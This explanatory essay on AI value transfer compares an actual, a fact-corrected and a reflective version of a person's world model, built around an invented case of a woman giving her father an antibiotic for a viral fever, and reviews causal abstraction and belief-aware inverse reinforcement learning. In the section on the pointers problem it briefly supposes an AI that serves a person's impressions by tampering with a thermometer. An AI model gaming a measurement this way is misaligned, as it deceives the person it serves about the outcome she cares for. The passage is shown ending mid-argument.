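# Actual or Idealized Human World Models as the Target for Value Transfer

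## What is translated, and which versions of a person's model it could aim at

Value transfer, a problem in AI alignment, is the task of getting an AI system to act on a particular person's values. People attach their values to things as they understand them, such as a parent's recovery, a fair trial, or a friend's happiness. An AI system may understand the same things in more detail and more accurately, and it must identify them in its own model of the world before it can act on the person's values. Sometimes it cannot, because the person is mistaken about how a thing works or whether it exists.

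Somebody therefore has to decide which version of the person's understanding the translation should aim at, and the choice can change what the AI does. The translation could aim at her current understanding, mistakes included, at the same understanding without its factual errors, or at the one she would reach after learning more and thinking it over.

In this invented example, Maya's father has a viral fever. She can give him an antibiotic or a fever reducer, or let him rest. She values clearing the infection at 10 and having his "vital heat" in balance at 5. Vital heat is an idea from old medicine, a warmth that keeps the body alive and that illness disturbs. She values giving the antibiotic at −2 and giving the fever reducer at −1. She believes the antibiotic will very probably clear the infection, but antibiotics do nothing to viruses, and the infection is equally likely to clear whatever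 she does.

| Option | Chance the infection clears, as Maya believes | True chance | Chance vital heat is in balance, as Maya believes | Cost to Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fever reducer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rest | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The vital heat column has no "true chance" beside it because medicine recognises no such quantity.

### Causal models and latent variables

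Maya's beliefs about the fever make up a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how the value of each depends on others. The model can be used to compute the effects of interventions. Each variable's rule is called its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. The flame level equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks equals the flame level times the meat's position (1 if on the grill, 0 if not). With the gas on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done.

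Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding the mechanism that normally sets it and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged. For example, someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, so that the flame is low regardless of the knob's setting. In the model, "flame = 1" replaces the old rule for the flame. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same, because changing an effect does not change its causes. A table of correlations could show that low flames go with low gas, but not what happens to either when somebody interferes with the other.

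When outcomes are uncertain, the model also includes probabilities for the background conditions it does not spell out, so an intervention produces a probability distribution over outcomes. In Maya's model, for example, the probability of clearance is 0.9 if her father takes the antibiotic and 0.3 if he doesn't.

There is some reason to expect a capable AI's model to be causal as well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data, however it was built or trained. *General agents contain world models* (2025) restates "robustly" as adapting to a sufficiently large set of shifts in the agent's circumstances. A system that had only worked in one steady environment might predict well there without having learned which way some of the causes run.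 But it is fair to assume that an AI that gives medical help to strangers has a causal model, one finer and more accurate than Maya's. That model would track viral counts, antibody levels and drug concentrations hour by hour, and would contain no causal path from the antibiotic to the virus.

Maya uses a thermometer and her father's colour and appetite to infer whether his infection is clearing. The infection and vital heat are both latent variables, which means that someone infers them and never observes them directly.

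### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly functions of latent variables in people's own models. He shows that the difficulty does not depend on human irrationality, because it arises even for an idealized person who has a causal model and always picks the action with the highest expected utility under it.

The inputs to Maya's values seem to be neither complete microscopic states of the world nor her own impressions. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening out of sight. She ranks a world lower if a news photograph happens to show a mass grave but doesn't notice the other genocides, so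 the AI concludes that she prefers genocides to go unreported. Similarly, an AI that served Maya's impressions could do so by tampering with the thermometer.

So the AI should care about the real thing that the latent variable stands for. The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. A latent variable may correspond to nothing. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and not merely want to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist.

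If the AI uses the person's model, it predicts badly, but if it uses its own, the inputs to her values may be undefined. Maya's case involves both problems, and a remedy for one need not fix the other. "Infection cleared" makes perfect sense outside her model, which only gets its chances wrong. "Vital heat" has no settled meaning outside her model, and her probabilities for it can hardly be wrong, since there is nothing for them to be wrong about.

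Wentworth did not think the problem was hopeless. A tree is a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and he argued that even an alien with very different concepts could notice that examining one tree teaches you about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) developed this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about a pair of observable things but explain them with different latent variables. The first agent can be sure that her latent variable is a function of the second's, whatever the second uses, if and only if hers meets two conditions. The observables must be independent of each other once you know the latent variable, and each observable alone must be enough to work the latent variable out. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both, because you can work it out from any one region of the gas, and once you know it,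 observing one region gives you no more information about distant ones. The translation still works approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

The guarantee assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, and Maya and the AI do not. Out of ten patients like her father on the antibiotic, she expects nine to recover and the AI expects four. They only have to agree about the observables in question, so many of her concepts may still translate. She and the AI would presumably make the same predictions about thermometer readings under the tongue and under the arm, so "body temperature" should translate easily. But the guarantee does not hold where her mistakes change what she expects to see, which is where it is most needed.

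### The abstraction map and its consistency condition

A proposed translation can also be tested directly. An abstraction map is a function from the states and interventions of the finer model to those of a coarser one. For Maya's father, it would map many detailed bodily states to the single state "infection cleared", and map both a week of large doses and five days of small doses to the same intervention, "give the antibiotic".

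The test comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe it as two routes that must end at the same place. Begin with an intervention in the finer model. On one route, work out the distribution of outcomes there and then map the outcomes up to the coarser model. On the other, map the intervention up first and work out the distribution in the coarser model. The two distributions have to be identical. Write P(i) for the finer model's distribution of outcomes under intervention i, Q(j) for the coarser model's distribution under its intervention j, τ for the map on states and ω for the map on interventions. The condition is then

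τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)), for every allowed intervention i.

When it holds, a person can reason in the coarse model alone without being wrong about the effects of her actions. Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical case where it fails. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that changed it through diet gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no rule relating total cholesterol to heart disease can be right for both. The problem in this case is the choice of variable. Maya's error is easier to repair because she has a good variable but the wrong mechanism.

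Beckers and Halpern objected that the condition was too easy to meet. If "do nothing" is the only allowed intervention and each model has only one possible background condition, two models of unrelated subjects pass the test in both directions. Their stricter version requires every coarse state to be the image of some fine state. It also requires the map on interventions to follow from the map on states, so that nobody can choose it separately to make the results agree. How much the condition establishes still depends on which interventions are allowed. An AI that checked Maya's model only on rest and the fever reducer would find it off by 0.1 and might conclude that she is quite well informed.

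### Why no faithful map fits Maya's model

Suppose we use the natural map, which takes every state in which the virus is gone from her father's body to "infection cleared" and every other state to "not cleared". Under the antibiotic, the chance of clearance is 0.4 by the route through the finer model and 0.9 by the route through Maya's model. The two differ by 0.5, so the condition fails.

The condition requires two distributions over whole outcomes to be equal, so they can't differ on even one variable. A map that matches "infection cleared" with actual clearance therefore fails by 0.5 on the antibiotic, whatever it does with vital heat or anything else.

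Requiring an exact match may be too strict. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) observe in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that nearly every useful coarse model is a little wrong, and they define a measure of how wrong. Each intervention has an expected distance between the outcomes of the two routes. The measure is the largest of these distances, when the two models' background conditions are paired to make it as small as possible. If a disagreement about clearance counts as a distance of 1, Maya's model scores at least 0.5, because no pairing can bring the expected distance for the antibiotic below that.

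Beckers and colleagues use the worst case across interventions, while other researchers take an average, and there is no agreed standard. With equal weight on the three options, Maya's average gap is about 0.23, which looks much better than her worst case. The worst case seems the better guide for choosing a treatment, because the AI has to compare all three options and a large error about one is enough to make the comparison unreliable.

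Experiments support the averaging approach as a way to catch bad models. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population and an old microprocessor. Each system had a coarse model known to be correct and some deliberately broken variants. Unlike measures that only compared observed behaviour, measures based on interventions could reliably distinguish the correct models from the broken ones. To do so, they also had to disturb the variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that these make no difference. About thirty sampled interventions were enough for most of the systems, but detecting an error that occurs in one case out of a hundred takes on the order of a hundred trials. Maya's error appears as soon as anyone considers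 the antibiotic, but a false belief about a rare complication could go undetected through many checks.

Maya's model can be made to pass by using a bad map. Suppose the last digit of her father's pulse count at midnight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Let the map count the infection as "cleared" if he has the antibiotic in his blood and the digit isn't 0, or if he has no antibiotic in his blood and the digit is 0, 1 or 2. The infection then counts as cleared with probability 0.9 with the antibiotic and 0.3 without it, so the two routes agree perfectly on that variable. A coin toss in the next room could stand in for vital heat in the same way. An AI that used this map would make Maya's 10 points depend on the last digit of a pulse count.

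This is a toy version of a general result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They also matched untrained language models, with random weights, to an algorithm for working out who receives what in a sentence, and the match scored 100% on a standard interventional test. Méloux and colleagues restrict their maps so that each fine variable feeds at most one coarse variable, but they concede that this restriction and their other checks together do not rule out a map contrived to pass.

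The consistency condition can therefore expose a mismatch, but it can't determine what Maya's words refer to. Her wishes make that plain enough for "infection cleared", since she wants the virus gone from her father's body and would be appalled to learn about the digit.

### Three targets

Rubenstein and colleagues note that one can fix any two of the finer model, the map and the coarser model, and ask what the third must be like for all three to fit together. Here the finer model is assumed to be accurate. If we also fix Maya's model, we get the pulse-digit map. If we instead require the map to keep its plain meaning, we must either change her model or drop the requirement that all three fit. The target is the version of a person's model that the abstraction map aims at, and the AI reads the person's values over that version's variables. There are three candidates for the target.

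**The actual model** is the causal model the person holds now, with its errors and gaps. Aiming at it keeps all her variables, mechanisms, probabilities and values. In Maya's model, the antibiotic still clears the infection with probability 0.9, and vital heat is still worth 5. The AI gives up consistency between the target's predictions and what will happen, because the true probability is 0.4, a gap of 0.5. Even if the AI knows the true figure, it doesn't use it to weigh her options.

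**The fact-corrected model** keeps Maya's variables and values but replaces false mechanisms and probabilities with accurate ones. She still values clearing the infection at 10, but the chance of clearance becomes 0.4 on every option, and the consistency condition now holds exactly for that variable. This works because the variable corresponds to something real. It would not work for someone who valued low total cholesterol for the sake of her heart. No accurate rule could replace hers until someone settled how often each kind of diet causes a change in the total, and splitting the variable in two would go beyond correcting facts. Correcting facts also does not settle what the AI should do about vital heat, a variable without a counterpart, or one that corresponds to nothing definite in the finer model. Vital heat has no accurate probability, so the AI needs a further rule, such as Peter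 de Blanc's method of mapping the states of an old model onto those of a new one.

**The reflective model** is the model and values Maya would have after a stated process of learning and reflection. Any part of either could change. She might learn some physiology and drop vital heat altogether, or decide that she had meant her father's comfort all along and give comfort its own weight. She might also revise the 10. A well-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would have an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

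Both altered targets depend on an idealization procedure, the stated process that turns the actual model into a fact-corrected or reflective one. For the fact-corrected model, the procedure can be fairly short, since it needs to state only which beliefs count as factual and whose figures replace them. For the reflective model, the procedure largely determines the result. A month with a medical textbook and a month with a traditional healer could leave Maya with different variables and different values. The phrase "what she would want on reflection" doesn't specify which result to use, so anyone proposing a reflective target has to name the procedure to define it.

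Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, after consideration, of a belief, a value or a change to either. Maya can give or withhold it for any of the three targets. She might accept 0.4 as soon as she sees the evidence on antibiotics and viruses. She might also reject a forecast that she will stop caring about vital heat within a year, even if the forecast is correct.

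## Working out which model a person holds

An AI that aims at any version of Maya's model first has to find out what she believes and what she values. It has to infer these mostly from her actions, which depend on both. If it gets her beliefs wrong, it will infer the wrong values to explain her actions.

Suppose an assistant sees Maya give her father the antibiotic when she could have let him rest, and assumes she knows that antibiotics do nothing to viruses. She would then expect a 0.4 chance of clearance and a 0.5 chance of balanced vital heat whichever she did, so neither outcome could explain her choice. If she chose what she thought best, she must value the act of giving the antibiotic at 0 or more. In fact she dislikes giving it, valuing the act at −2, and does it because she expects the antibiotic to work.

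Her real beliefs lead to a different conclusion from the same choice. She thinks the antibiotic raises the chance of clearance from 0.3 to 0.9, which is worth 6 points to her. Her choice therefore supports the weaker but true conclusion that she values the act of giving it at −6 or more.

The assistant's mistake would make all three targets wrong. It would get both the mechanisms and the values in Maya's actual model wrong. Correcting the facts would not help, because the assistant has to tell an error apart from a value before it can correct the error, and it thinks Maya already believes the right figure. The correction would also leave values unchanged, including a liking for antibiotics that she doesn't have. A reflective procedure would start from the same wrong model.

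The assistant assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call "rational expectations." Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a strong assumption. It is useful in practice because an analyst with enough data can estimate the true probabilities and treat them as the person's beliefs.

### Inferring beliefs and values together

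Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of estimating a person's reward function from her behaviour. The reward function gives the value she attaches to each action in each situation. In the usual Bayesian form, an observer starts with a prior over reward functions R and updates it on the observed behaviour ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

To work out P(ζ | R), the observer has to say what the person expects her actions to lead to. The usual method fills this in with the true dynamics, which are the actual probabilities with which each action leads to each outcome. The joint method treats the dynamics she believes in, T̃, as a second unknown:

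P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

Both methods also need a rule that links values to choices. The usual rule is noisy rationality, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its expected value. Under this rule, the person usually chooses the option she thinks is best but sometimes chooses another by mistake.

Here are three accounts of Maya that the joint method would have to consider.

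| Account of Maya | Value of clearing the infection | Believed chance with the antibiotic | Believed chance without it | Value of giving the antibiotic | Lead of the antibiotic over rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken (the truth) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −2 | 4 |
| Well informed, fond of antibiotics | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hostile to her father, and mistaken | −10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −2 | 4 |

In all three accounts the fever reducer scores 1 point below rest, so they all predict that Maya will choose the antibiotic about 98% of the time. A posterior over rewards alone can include only the account in which she is well informed. The joint posterior includes all three, but their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior, however often she repeats the choice.

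A different choice can distinguish some of these explanations. If her father sprains his ankle, a Maya who likes giving antibiotics will still give him antibiotics. The mistaken Maya and the hostile one will not, because he has no infection to clear or prolong.

This lack of information is a general problem. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns in a decision problem with the number of values that can be learned from behaviour. By their formula, a problem with two states and three actions has seventeen unknowns, covering rewards, beliefs and the weight the person gives the future, while a complete record of the person's choice probabilities provides only four values.

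### Early experiments

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, tested the joint method on a story about coffee. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through some buildings. She doesn't know the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows they are unlocked concludes that she prefers the fast-food place.

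The researchers turned this into three grid mazes and simulated four kinds of walker, who differed in which goal they preferred and whether they knew about the unlocked buildings. The walker who preferred the bakery but did not know about the buildings could reach it in only one maze. From her three walks, the rewards-only method inferred with confidence that she preferred fast food. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred the bakery, because in one maze her ignorance made no difference and her choice there revealed her preference.

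They also showed the walks to 100 people and asked what each walker knew and preferred. When the walker knew about the buildings, 99% of the judges correctly identified a preference for the bakery and 98% a preference for fast food. When she didn't know about them, 98% correctly identified a preference for fast food but only 70% a preference for the bakery, which is still well above chance. The judges' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the rewards-only method's, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios.

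The judges had help that an assistant would not have with Maya. They knew from the instructions that walkers might overlook the openings and that each walker heads for her favourite goal if she thinks she can reach it. The algorithm also had help, because it had only two possible beliefs to choose between, both written in by hand. Rane and colleagues accept that such a short list would not be enough in the real world.

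They also give a bound on what it can cost to ignore the person's beliefs. It compares how well two policies do on the true task, one learned with the person's believed dynamics T̃ and one learned on the assumption that she plans with the true dynamics T:

gap in performance ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁.

R_max is the largest reward in any one step, and γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. The last factor is the largest disagreement about any action, summed over its possible outcomes. For Maya and the antibiotic, the disagreement is 1, with 0.5 from "cleared" and 0.5 from "not cleared". With γ at 0.9, the bound is 90 times R_max. But the best and worst possible total rewards differ by at most 20 times R_max, so the bound rules nothing out for an error as large as hers. It is more informative for small errors, where it shows how quickly the possible loss grows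 as future rewards get more weight.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) split the problem into two stages. They first used tasks with known goals to find the dynamics under which a person's actions would make sense. They then held those dynamics fixed as the person's beliefs and inferred her goals in new tasks. The first stage needs several tasks, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything a person did in a single task.

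In one simulation, the user had mixed up the movement controls on a grid of 49 squares, and the method recovered her beliefs more accurately when it had demonstrations of her aiming for more of the squares. In another, the user steered a point as if inertia did not exist, and the method recovered that belief. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on demonstrations from a user with scrambled controls, but it learned accurate rewards when given the recovered beliefs. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than recovering the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say their own algorithm could in principle estimate both together, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to learn.

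They then had twelve people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the dynamics that best explained their play ran slower than the real game. To help the players, the researchers' software used these dynamics to work out where the player expected each key press to take the craft. It then chose the action that would take the craft there in the real game, a very small-scale case of value transfer from the player's model to the true one.

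With the assistance, players landed more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. It is less clear that the software had correctly inferred their beliefs. Nobody knows what the players believed about the physics, and the assistance slowed the craft by 30%, which might help players whatever they believed. The study compared the assistance only with no assistance, not with a simple slowdown.

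The two-stage method suggests that an assistant could study Maya through a task in which her values are beyond doubt, such as a quiz that pays her for predicting which patients will recover. Rawat and Rust report a similar study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players. It seems safe to assume that a server wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues could infer each server's beliefs about the chances of winning from the direction of the serves.

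### Work since 2025

Newer systems need less hand-written input. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model judge how likely a proposed belief is, given what the person has observed and previously believed. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) infers beliefs from behaviour without examples labelled with the right belief, and its belief predictions were often among the best on standard tests. Altering an inferred belief systematically changed the predicted actions, so the predictions depended at least partly on the inferred beliefs. But those tests involve a single step and a few mutually exclusive beliefs. Other work focuses on particular settings, such as Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies people who judge an AI's conduct from partial observations.

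A language model could supply many more candidate beliefs than the two in the coffee experiment, surely including "antibiotics cure viral infections", but its instructions still matter. One of the prompts in *AutoToM* tells the language model that a belief that doesn't match the actual state is very unlikely. That is sensible when the person whose belief is being inferred can see the state, but it would lead the model to rate Maya's actual belief as unlikely.

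Some of the newest theory leaves out false beliefs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the objective, or whose choices are more or less random than the observer assumes. For randomness, the bound on her shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 20% mismatch counts four times as much as a 10% one. But the paper still assumes that she plans with the right dynamics in every environment, which Maya does not do.

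### Why behaviour and simplicity do not settle the split

More data and better algorithms will not be enough by themselves. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this is true even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

A person can be described as a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, so it includes her skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. Any reward function can fit the behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from it.

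Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explanations that pair a person's values with a way of choosing actions, and they measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it with little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs are about that simple. In one, the person values nothing and just behaves this way. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and picks the most rewarding action at each moment. Both take only a few more lines of code than the behaviour, so they are among the simplest explanations.

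Choosing the simplest explanation of Maya's behaviour does not even determine whether she is for or against something. If we reverse every reward in the correct pair of planner and reward function, and make the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The reversed pair describes Maya as wanting her father to stay ill and reliably acting against her own wishes.

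The last step is that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A sensible explanation needs a lot of detail about a person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's judgement varies between occasions, so the explanation would have to include choices that the behaviour does not determine. They add that a long search has found no simple recipe. The step seems plausible, but the argument does not depend heavily on it. If the sensible explanation were as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity would still give no reason to choose it.

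They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and where she has gone wrong.

Joint inference relies on such an assumption when it models people as choosing well given their own beliefs and desires. This rules out the Maya who acts against her own wishes. It does not rule out the hostile Maya in the table, who wants the infection to last and chooses sensibly given her false belief that antibiotics prolong it. A prior that favours beliefs close to the truth does not reliably exclude her either, because her largest error about the chance of clearance is 0.3, while the real Maya's is 0.5. The hostile account is unlikely because daughters usually want their fathers to get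 well, but somebody has to put that into the prior.

### How accurate the account of the person has to be

No account of a person's beliefs and biases will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

The discouraging result covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data and any assumed account of how people choose, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities are as close as you like to the assumed ones in every situation, but whose rewards the observer gets badly wrong. Each observed action was this person's most likely choice, yet the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward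 functions. The proof constructs this person by changing the assumed probabilities at exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think that real people are unlikely to differ from the assumed account in this way.

The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity in the rewards. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. When this holds for both the person and the assumed account of her,

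expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the assumed ones. If the inaccuracy is in what the observer takes her to believe about the dynamics, the divergence is in turn at most proportional to the size of that inaccuracy. The bound therefore shrinks steadily as the observer gets closer to her real beliefs.

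Maya's case follows this pattern. If the assistant thought she put the chance of clearance with the antibiotic at 0.8, it would conclude that she values giving it at at least −5 instead of −6, so an error of 0.1 about her belief moves the conclusion by 1 point. The assistant that assumed she believed the true probabilities was much further off about her beliefs, and its conclusion moved by 6 points.

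Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and in Lunar Lander data from ten people. As they gradually shifted the observer's assumption from near-perfect play to an imitation of how the ten people played, the error in the inferred reward fell. But the observer had to infer only the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than a person's values. They also found simple navigation tasks where log-concavity fails, and they warn that someone who relied on the bound there could be badly wrong without knowing it.

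Their theorems also assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the account of the person were right. That assumption may not hold for Maya, because all three accounts fit her choices equally well. The encouraging result therefore supports refining an account that is already roughly correct, but it doesn't help us choose between accounts that make the same predictions.

### What choices over interventions would reveal

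Watching someone choose among her usual options may not reveal what she would expect in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for an AI system that chooses between two medical treatments, though the mathematics applies to any agent with a causal model. In the example, two causal models agree about everything observed so far but disagree about what would happen if the patients also took a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model gives the treatments success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives 0.8 and 0.4, so they recommend opposite treatments. An observer can't tell which model the agent has, even though the agent's beliefs about its usual options are correct.

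It would help to know how the person ranks interventions she doesn't normally face. Suppose Maya is offered a cure that is certain to work, in addition to the antibiotic. The real Maya thinks her father already has a 0.9 chance of recovery, so the offer is worth 1 point to her. It is worth 6 points to the well-informed Maya, who puts his chance at 0.4. The hostile Maya would give up 9 points to prevent it. Her response would therefore separate three accounts that her ordinary choices between antibiotic, fever reducer and rest could never separate.

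Halpern and Piermont (2024) turned this idea into a general theorem in *Subjective Causality*. If, in some fully described situation, a person doesn't care whether you give the antibiotic alone or give it and also set the infection to "cleared", an observer can treat her as believing that the antibiotic clears the infection in that situation. With enough such comparisons, the observer can reconstruct the mechanisms in her model one by one.

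The theorem gives five conditions on a person's preferences over interventions, including conditional ones such as "if he has a fever, give the fever reducer". Her preferences must be consistent enough for expected utilities to represent them. She must have no doubt about the mechanisms, so any uncertainty she has is about background conditions. After any intervention, every other variable must still have some value. Setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing, and there must be no causal loops. Her preferences meet these conditions if and only if some causal model, probability distribution and utility function together reproduce them. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) had already given conditions under which preferences determine a unique diagram of what causes what. Halpern and Piermont's result also recovers the rules that connect the variables.

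A person's preferences determine a unique causal model only if, after each intervention, every other variable has exactly one value that the person thinks would make no difference if someone set it by hand. This fails where the person is indifferent. If Maya doesn't care what the thermometer reads for its own sake, we may not be able to tell from her preferences what she thinks will happen to the reading. This gap is tolerable for the purpose of serving her values, at least until the reading affects something she does care about.

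The practical obstacles are more serious. Nobody can set an infection to "cleared" by hand, so the crucial comparisons are hypothetical and rely on what Maya says she would choose. The theorem covers only single decisions, not plans with several steps. Its conditions also exclude doubts about a mechanism, such as whether antibiotics work on viruses, unless they are rewritten as doubts about background conditions. Finally, the theorem assumes that Maya's choices reveal her preferences, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must bring. A Maya who had the opposite preferences and always chose against them would give the same answer to the question about the certain cure.

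The observer also has to know which variables to ask about. An assistant that had never heard of vital heat would not think to ask about it. Even hearing Maya use the term would not be enough to show what she means by it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", all of which fit what the linguist sees. Similarly, when Maya says that her father's vital heat is low, she might mean his temperature, his energy or the old medical idea.

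### Whether there is one model to find

All these methods look for the model behind a person's choices, but she may use different models for different choices. The coffee experiment draws on value-guided construal, a theory by Mark Ho and colleagues that people build a simplified model for each task, leaving out details that don't seem worth the effort. Someone who walks around an unlocked building instead of through it may not know it is unlocked, or she may know but not be thinking about it. Similarly, Reddy and colleagues suggest that their players might understand the physics perfectly well but find it too demanding to plan with in a fast game.

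This affects what counts as Maya's actual model. Suppose she once read that antibiotics don't work on viruses and would remember it if asked, but at three in the morning she is going by a simpler rule that medicine cures infections. The model she is using gives the antibiotic a 0.9 chance of success, while the fuller model she could draw on gives the correct 0.4. If the fuller model is her actual model, it already matches the fact-corrected model on this point, and the choice between those two targets makes no difference.

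The fuller model seems the better candidate. The model in use was built for one choice, and Maya would probably disown an error that disappears as soon as someone mentions it. Her behaviour that night cannot show which model she has, but her response to a reminder can. An assistant could ask whether she remembers what kind of infection antibiotics treat, without telling her the answer. If she changes her mind, she had only overlooked the fact, but if she doesn't, the error is probably part of what she believes. Even a neutral question may lead her to consider new things, so the reminder has to stay close to what she already knows. Otherwise, it becomes the first step of an idealization procedure.

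Maya's model may also change while the assistant is studying it. Reddy and colleagues assume the model stays fixed, which they think reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it hard to control. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption and studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. If Maya's father does not improve on the antibiotic, she may lose some of her confidence in it by the end of the week. An assistant that pooled her choices from Monday and Friday would infer a level of confidence in between, which she may not have had on either day.

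## Using the person's model as it stands

Once the assistant has worked out what Maya believes and values, the simplest thing it can do is act on both. It then scores the three options exactly as she would.

| Option | Infection | Vital heat | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Rest | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Fever reducer | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

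The antibiotic scores 4 points higher, so the assistant gives Maya's father a drug that can't help him. Maya loses 2 points and gains nothing.

There are serious arguments for using her model despite this, though many people would see it as reason enough to correct her facts. The most developed argument starts from what she would want a helper to do.

### Why she might want a helper to use her beliefs

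In *Policy Alignment* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski considers an AI that knows a person's utility function exactly and maximizes it according to its own beliefs. He argues that this AI is still not fully aligned with her. If she were perfectly rational and could choose the helper's action herself, she would choose the action a that maximizes

Σ P_H(s | the helper does a) · U_H(s), summed over all possible worlds s,

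where P_H stands for her probabilities and U_H for her utilities. An AI that puts its own probabilities in place of P_H is maximizing something else, and it may do things she strongly wants it not to do.

Suppose the AI thinks a plan will very probably do a lot of good, the person thinks it will very probably do harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that combines the person's utilities with its own beliefs goes ahead. Demski thinks it shouldn't, though he admits that such an AI might try to avoid this situation because it would know that people want a say in big decisions. Maya's case is a small version of the same disagreement. She believes that if the assistant lets her father rest, it cuts his chance of recovery from 0.9 to 0.3.

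Demski responds to the objection that the person's beliefs are bad by arguing that they include beliefs about what to trust. If she trusts some algorithm's probabilities more than her own, a helper that uses her beliefs will use the algorithm's probabilities, because she would want it to.

We can work this out for Maya. Suppose that if she learned the assistant disagreed with her about antibiotics, she would give a probability of q to its being right and 1 − q to her own view. The antibiotic beats rest by 4 points if she is right and loses by 2 if the assistant is right, so its expected lead is

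4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q.

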